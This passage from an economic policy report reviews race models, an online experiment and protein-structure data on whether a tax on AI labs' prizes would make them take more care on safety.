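Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the race becomes safer when a competitor leaves. In the small model, if the total budget stays at its original three-firm level, the risk is 28.1% when six firms share it, 25.0% with three, 21.9% with two and 13.7% with one. More labs also raise the risk in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, even in calibrated cases where each additional lab brings its own hazard and the labs respond by doing less capability research. Polborn (2025) finds the opposite in a model where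 restraint uses no resources.

Even a monopolist takes risks, and in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms never stop development sooner than a monopolist would. Two firms may go further if a rival's progress makes a firm's own progress more valuable. But if a rival's progress does not change the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, and the firms can see each other's decisions, they stop exactly where a monopolist would, so a tax that drove one of them out would not improve safety.

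Entry can also be too low. Choi and colleagues find that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risks themselves, so fewer firms may enter than would maximise their combined profits. If some labs are already waiting for others to find out what is safe, a tax that discourages entry could make the shortage worse.

The effect of entry also depends on who enters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve welfare, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. Their model also suggests that if one private firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less confident of this, because rivals' responses depend on how the prize is structured.

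A tax on the prize would raise money only after somebody had won, which is too late to fund a public project. The government would have to borrow against the future revenue or use other taxes. Taxing the labs' current income would reduce the budgets they use for safety as well as for speed.

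## Evidence on whether larger prizes lead to less care

Most race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and make it. Only experiments and data from real races can show whether people take less care when the prize is larger. The experiment closest to an AI race builds on a model that makes a weaker assumption, that players copy whatever has worked for others.

### Copying what succeeds

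Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race between two developers that takes W rounds of safe work to finish. In each round, a developer plays Safe, which costs c and advances it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and advances it s steps (s > 1). The two share a small benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback in which it loses all its earnings. If it plays Unsafe half the time, the probability is half as large.

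The developers belong to a population, usually of 100. From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the better the other has done. The three strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting with Safe and then repeating the rival's last move.

Han and colleagues find two thresholds for races in which the prize is far larger than the benefits along the way. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

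p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off.

The prize appears in neither formula. To see why, set b to 4, c to 1 and s to 1.5, and let X be the prize divided by the number of rounds, B/W. If nobody catches and penalises unsafe developers, the average payoffs per round are:

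| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | X/2 + 1 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r)(1.5X + 2.4) | (1 − p_r)(0.75X + 2) |

Safe play has the advantage over unsafe play if its row has the larger total:

0.5X + 1.6 > (1 − p_r)(2.25X + 4.4).

When X is very large, the constants hardly matter and X cancels out, which leaves the threshold of 78%. As in Polborn's model, a larger prize gives a reckless player more to win but also more to lose.

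Smaller prizes do make a difference. The thresholds below are this report's own calculation from the paper's full conditions, using the same numbers and assuming a long race:

| Prize per round (X) | Risk above which "always safe" beats "always unsafe" | Risk above which "conditionally safe" does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 25% |
| 2 | 71% | 53% |
| 4 | 73% | 62% |
| 50 | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 76.9% |
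| Very large | 77.8% | 77.8% |

If the prize per round is 4, the same as the benefit the rivals share each round, a tax that halves the prize makes conditional safety viable at a risk of 53% instead of 62%. If the prize is 100, as in the paper's main example of a short race, halving it changes almost nothing. A flat tax on every payoff, with the cost of safety deductible, would have no effect at any prize size.

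Han and colleagues also let a setback hit the safe rival, and find that the two thresholds for large prizes stay the same. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns only 0.6 a round and so has almost nothing to lose in a shared disaster. The result would not carry over to people who also value staying alive.

Safe play spreads less easily when more developers compete. With five developers instead of two, it spreads more easily than unsafe play only if the risk is above 94%, because a group of five is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds less unsafe play when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. The paper keeps the prize fixed at 10,000. Its networks have at least 100 members,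 so the result has little bearing on a race between half a dozen labs.

### An AI race played for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into an online experiment. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

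Participants also earned a little in each round, in units worth 2 pence:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and tied companies split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would take away all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair.

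The prize was £2 in every race, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger prize makes people less careful. It does show how people respond to danger when the prize stays the same, and they responded surprisingly little:

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe (from round 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They later added the 10% condition, where people played Unsafe significantly more often than in either of the others. But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% and 43% of the others. The simple test also treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. In a regression that accounts for both problems, the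 differences between the three conditions are no longer significant.

Attitudes to risk did not predict whether participants played Unsafe either. Participants had shown these attitudes before the race by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The rival's behaviour mattered much more. The odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, in a regression that also includes the player's own last move and their positions. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though the evidence for this is weaker.

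The evidence is mixed on whether falling behind is the main cause of unsafe play, as the paper's title claims. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move. When the player had just played Unsafe, the estimate instead suggests that leaders take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and warn that the regressions do not establish cause and effect.

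### What the fixed prize still reveals

The payoffs help to explain why so many people took risks. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, a player who plays Unsafe once against a rival who never does finishes half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. The chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player expects about 90 units from the prize instead of the 50 a tie would bring.

Over a race of average length, two players who always play Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always play Unsafe expect 27.2 units each if the maximum risk is 60%, and 6.8 if it is 90%. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% would have had good reason to be more careful than those facing 60%, but they were not.

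This bears indirectly on taxes. For a winner who always plays Unsafe, raising the risk from 60% to 90% cuts the expected value of the prize from 40 units to 10. If people barely react to a change that large, they might not react much to a moderate tax on the prize. Chief executives with advisers and billions of dollars at stake may well calculate more carefully than people playing for £2, but they may be just as prone to copying a rival's last move.

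Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted the copying model to their data. In the best-fitting version, players copy success only weakly. They would copy someone who had earned 50 units more than they had just 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore reproduces the overall pattern only if payoffs, including the prize, have a weak influence on behaviour.

It would be easy to run the same race with different prizes. The calculation here compares a player who is always safe with one who is always unsafe, when the rival is always unsafe:

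| Prize | Maximum risk | Always unsafe | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 60% | 17.2 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 90% | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 90% | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Halving the prize to 50 should make no difference at 60%, but at 90% it would make safety the better response to a reckless rival. If participants at 90% chose safety more often with the smaller prize, that would be direct evidence that smaller prizes can make people more careful.

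Such an experiment would still not include a disaster that harms every player. In the existing one, a player can avoid all danger by losing, and at the 90% maximum, deliberately staying half a step behind can be a good strategy. A careful AI company that falls behind can still be harmed if its rival's system causes a catastrophe. The existing experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another than evidence of how much risk firms would accept.

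### Risk-taking in tournaments

In a tournament, pay depends on rank, so an experimenter can vary the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's. Fernández Domingos and Han cite six studies of tournaments and contests, published between 1987 and 2023. In their summary, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. They add that the effect depends on the contest's rules and on the contestants' gender, current position and earlier results.

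The finding about winner-take-all contests supports the first premise of the argument for a tax, that a larger payoff gap makes developers less careful. However, the finding is about how unequally a contest divides its rewards, not how large the rewards are.

An invented example shows when the size of the gap between the prizes for winning and losing should matter. A contestant is sure to score 90 by playing safe, and the rival is sure to score 100. A gamble would give the contestant a 40% chance of scoring 110 and a 60% chance of scoring 60. If pay depends only on rank, the contestant should gamble whether winning pays an extra £1 or £1 million, because playing safe always loses. But the gamble lowers the average score from 90 to 80, so if each point is also worth £1, gambling costs £10 on average and is worthwhile only if the gap is more than £25. Reducing the gap from £40 to £20 would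 then remove the reason to gamble, but reducing it from £400 to £200 would not.

Tournaments are therefore good evidence about competitors who are behind and have little to lose, as a struggling AI lab might be. But when a contestant's gamble fails in a tournament, the rival's reward normally stays intact, and the rival often becomes more likely to win it. In an AI race, a failed gamble could harm everyone, including a lab that had been certain to win.

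### Races to solve protein structures

The best evidence from real races comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), which studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but a team that takes longer can usually produce a more accurate one.

In their model, the value of a project to a team is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [pθ₁ + (1 − p)θ₂].

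Here m is the time the team spends on the project, r is its discount rate, P is the project's potential importance and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves as m increases. The team finishes first with probability p. It gets a share θ₁ of the credit if it finishes first and a smaller share θ₂ otherwise.

P multiplies the whole expression, so once a team has started and its chance of having a rival is fixed, a more important project gives it no extra reason to hurry. A proportional profit tax had no effect in the 2013 race model for the same reason. But teams also decide how much to invest in starting a project, and they invest more if P is high. Important projects therefore attract more rivals, and the fear of being beaten makes each team hurry. A wider gap between θ₁ and θ₂ makes a team hurry even if the number of rivals stays the same.

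Hill and Stein test the model on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure for accuracy. They measure each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers will cite it, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the organism it comes from. They then compare proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

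Among ordinary university and industry teams, the more promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than the less promising ones, which had about a 6% chance. Teams finished work on the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 1.8 years, and the quality of the work was substantially lower, by 0.7 standard deviations.

Quality might also be lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size and complexity reduced the effect on quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also look at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map many proteins rather than to publish first. 19% of these groups' structures led to a publication, compared with 83% for the other teams. The quality of the structural genomics groups' work fell much less as potential rose. If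 that smaller fall reflects difficulty alone, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations.

This comparison is probably the closest thing to a test of the payoff gap outside a laboratory. The structural genomics groups gain less from coming first, and they do better work on the proteins that other teams rush. But they also differ in choosing simpler proteins on average and in often not writing a paper, which lets them finish more than a year sooner. Speed is therefore a poor measure of carelessness when teams do different amounts of work.

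Rewards in this field are also far from winner-take-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. If citations were all that mattered and a failed project were worth nothing, enmity would be only 0.21. Scientists seem to hurry even when second place is rewarded fairly well, although losers may also miss out on jobs or prestige that citations do not measure.

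### A survey that separates prize from competition

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey of 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine a project likely to appear in a leading journal, and others to imagine one likely to appear in a less prominent journal. The first group estimated a 72% chance that another team was working on something very similar, and the second estimated 57%.

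In a separate question, some respondents imagined a project that almost certainly had a rival, and others imagined one that almost certainly did not. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. Their planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, scored only 3.4% lower on a simple index, so they expected to hurry but keep most of their precautions.

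A larger survey drew 8,237 responses across several sciences. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all. The link between a project's importance and the expected number of rivals was unusually strong in structural biology, so larger prizes may cause less rushing in other fields than in structural biology.

Neither survey had a question on how careful people would be if the prize grew and the competition stayed the same. The results support an indirect link, in which a bigger prize leads to more rivals and more rivals lead to less care. The answers are also only scientists' predictions of their own behaviour, and nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply.

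### From proteins to AI firms

The first step in that chain may be weaker for AI. A protein scientist can choose among thousands of projects and often has no rival, while the leading AI companies already know they have several. If a tax led one of six labs to quit, the other five would still be racing, whereas a protein team that loses its only rival has no one left to race. A smaller prize could still reduce how much investors put into the labs, but the protein data do not show whether less money would make an existing race safer.

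The effect of θ₁ and θ₂ does not depend on anyone leaving, so if it carries over to AI development, a policy that narrows the difference between the rewards for first and second place should slow firms down even if none drop out. In the protein model, a tax with a threshold or a payment to losers could do this. A flat tax on all rewards could improve quality only by discouraging teams from starting, and only if they could not deduct the cost of getting started.

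The harm also differs. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a poor protein structure mainly damages the work of the team that made it and of the people who use it, and later teams often correct it. Hill and Stein find that new versions eventually recover about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, and they estimate the cost of improving rushed structures since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

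It is unclear whether this difference makes AI developers more or less careful. They have far more to lose than a scientist whose protein structure is inaccurate, which should make them more careful. But slowing down may not protect them from a rival's mistake, whereas a protein scientist who takes an extra six months can be sure of a better structure.
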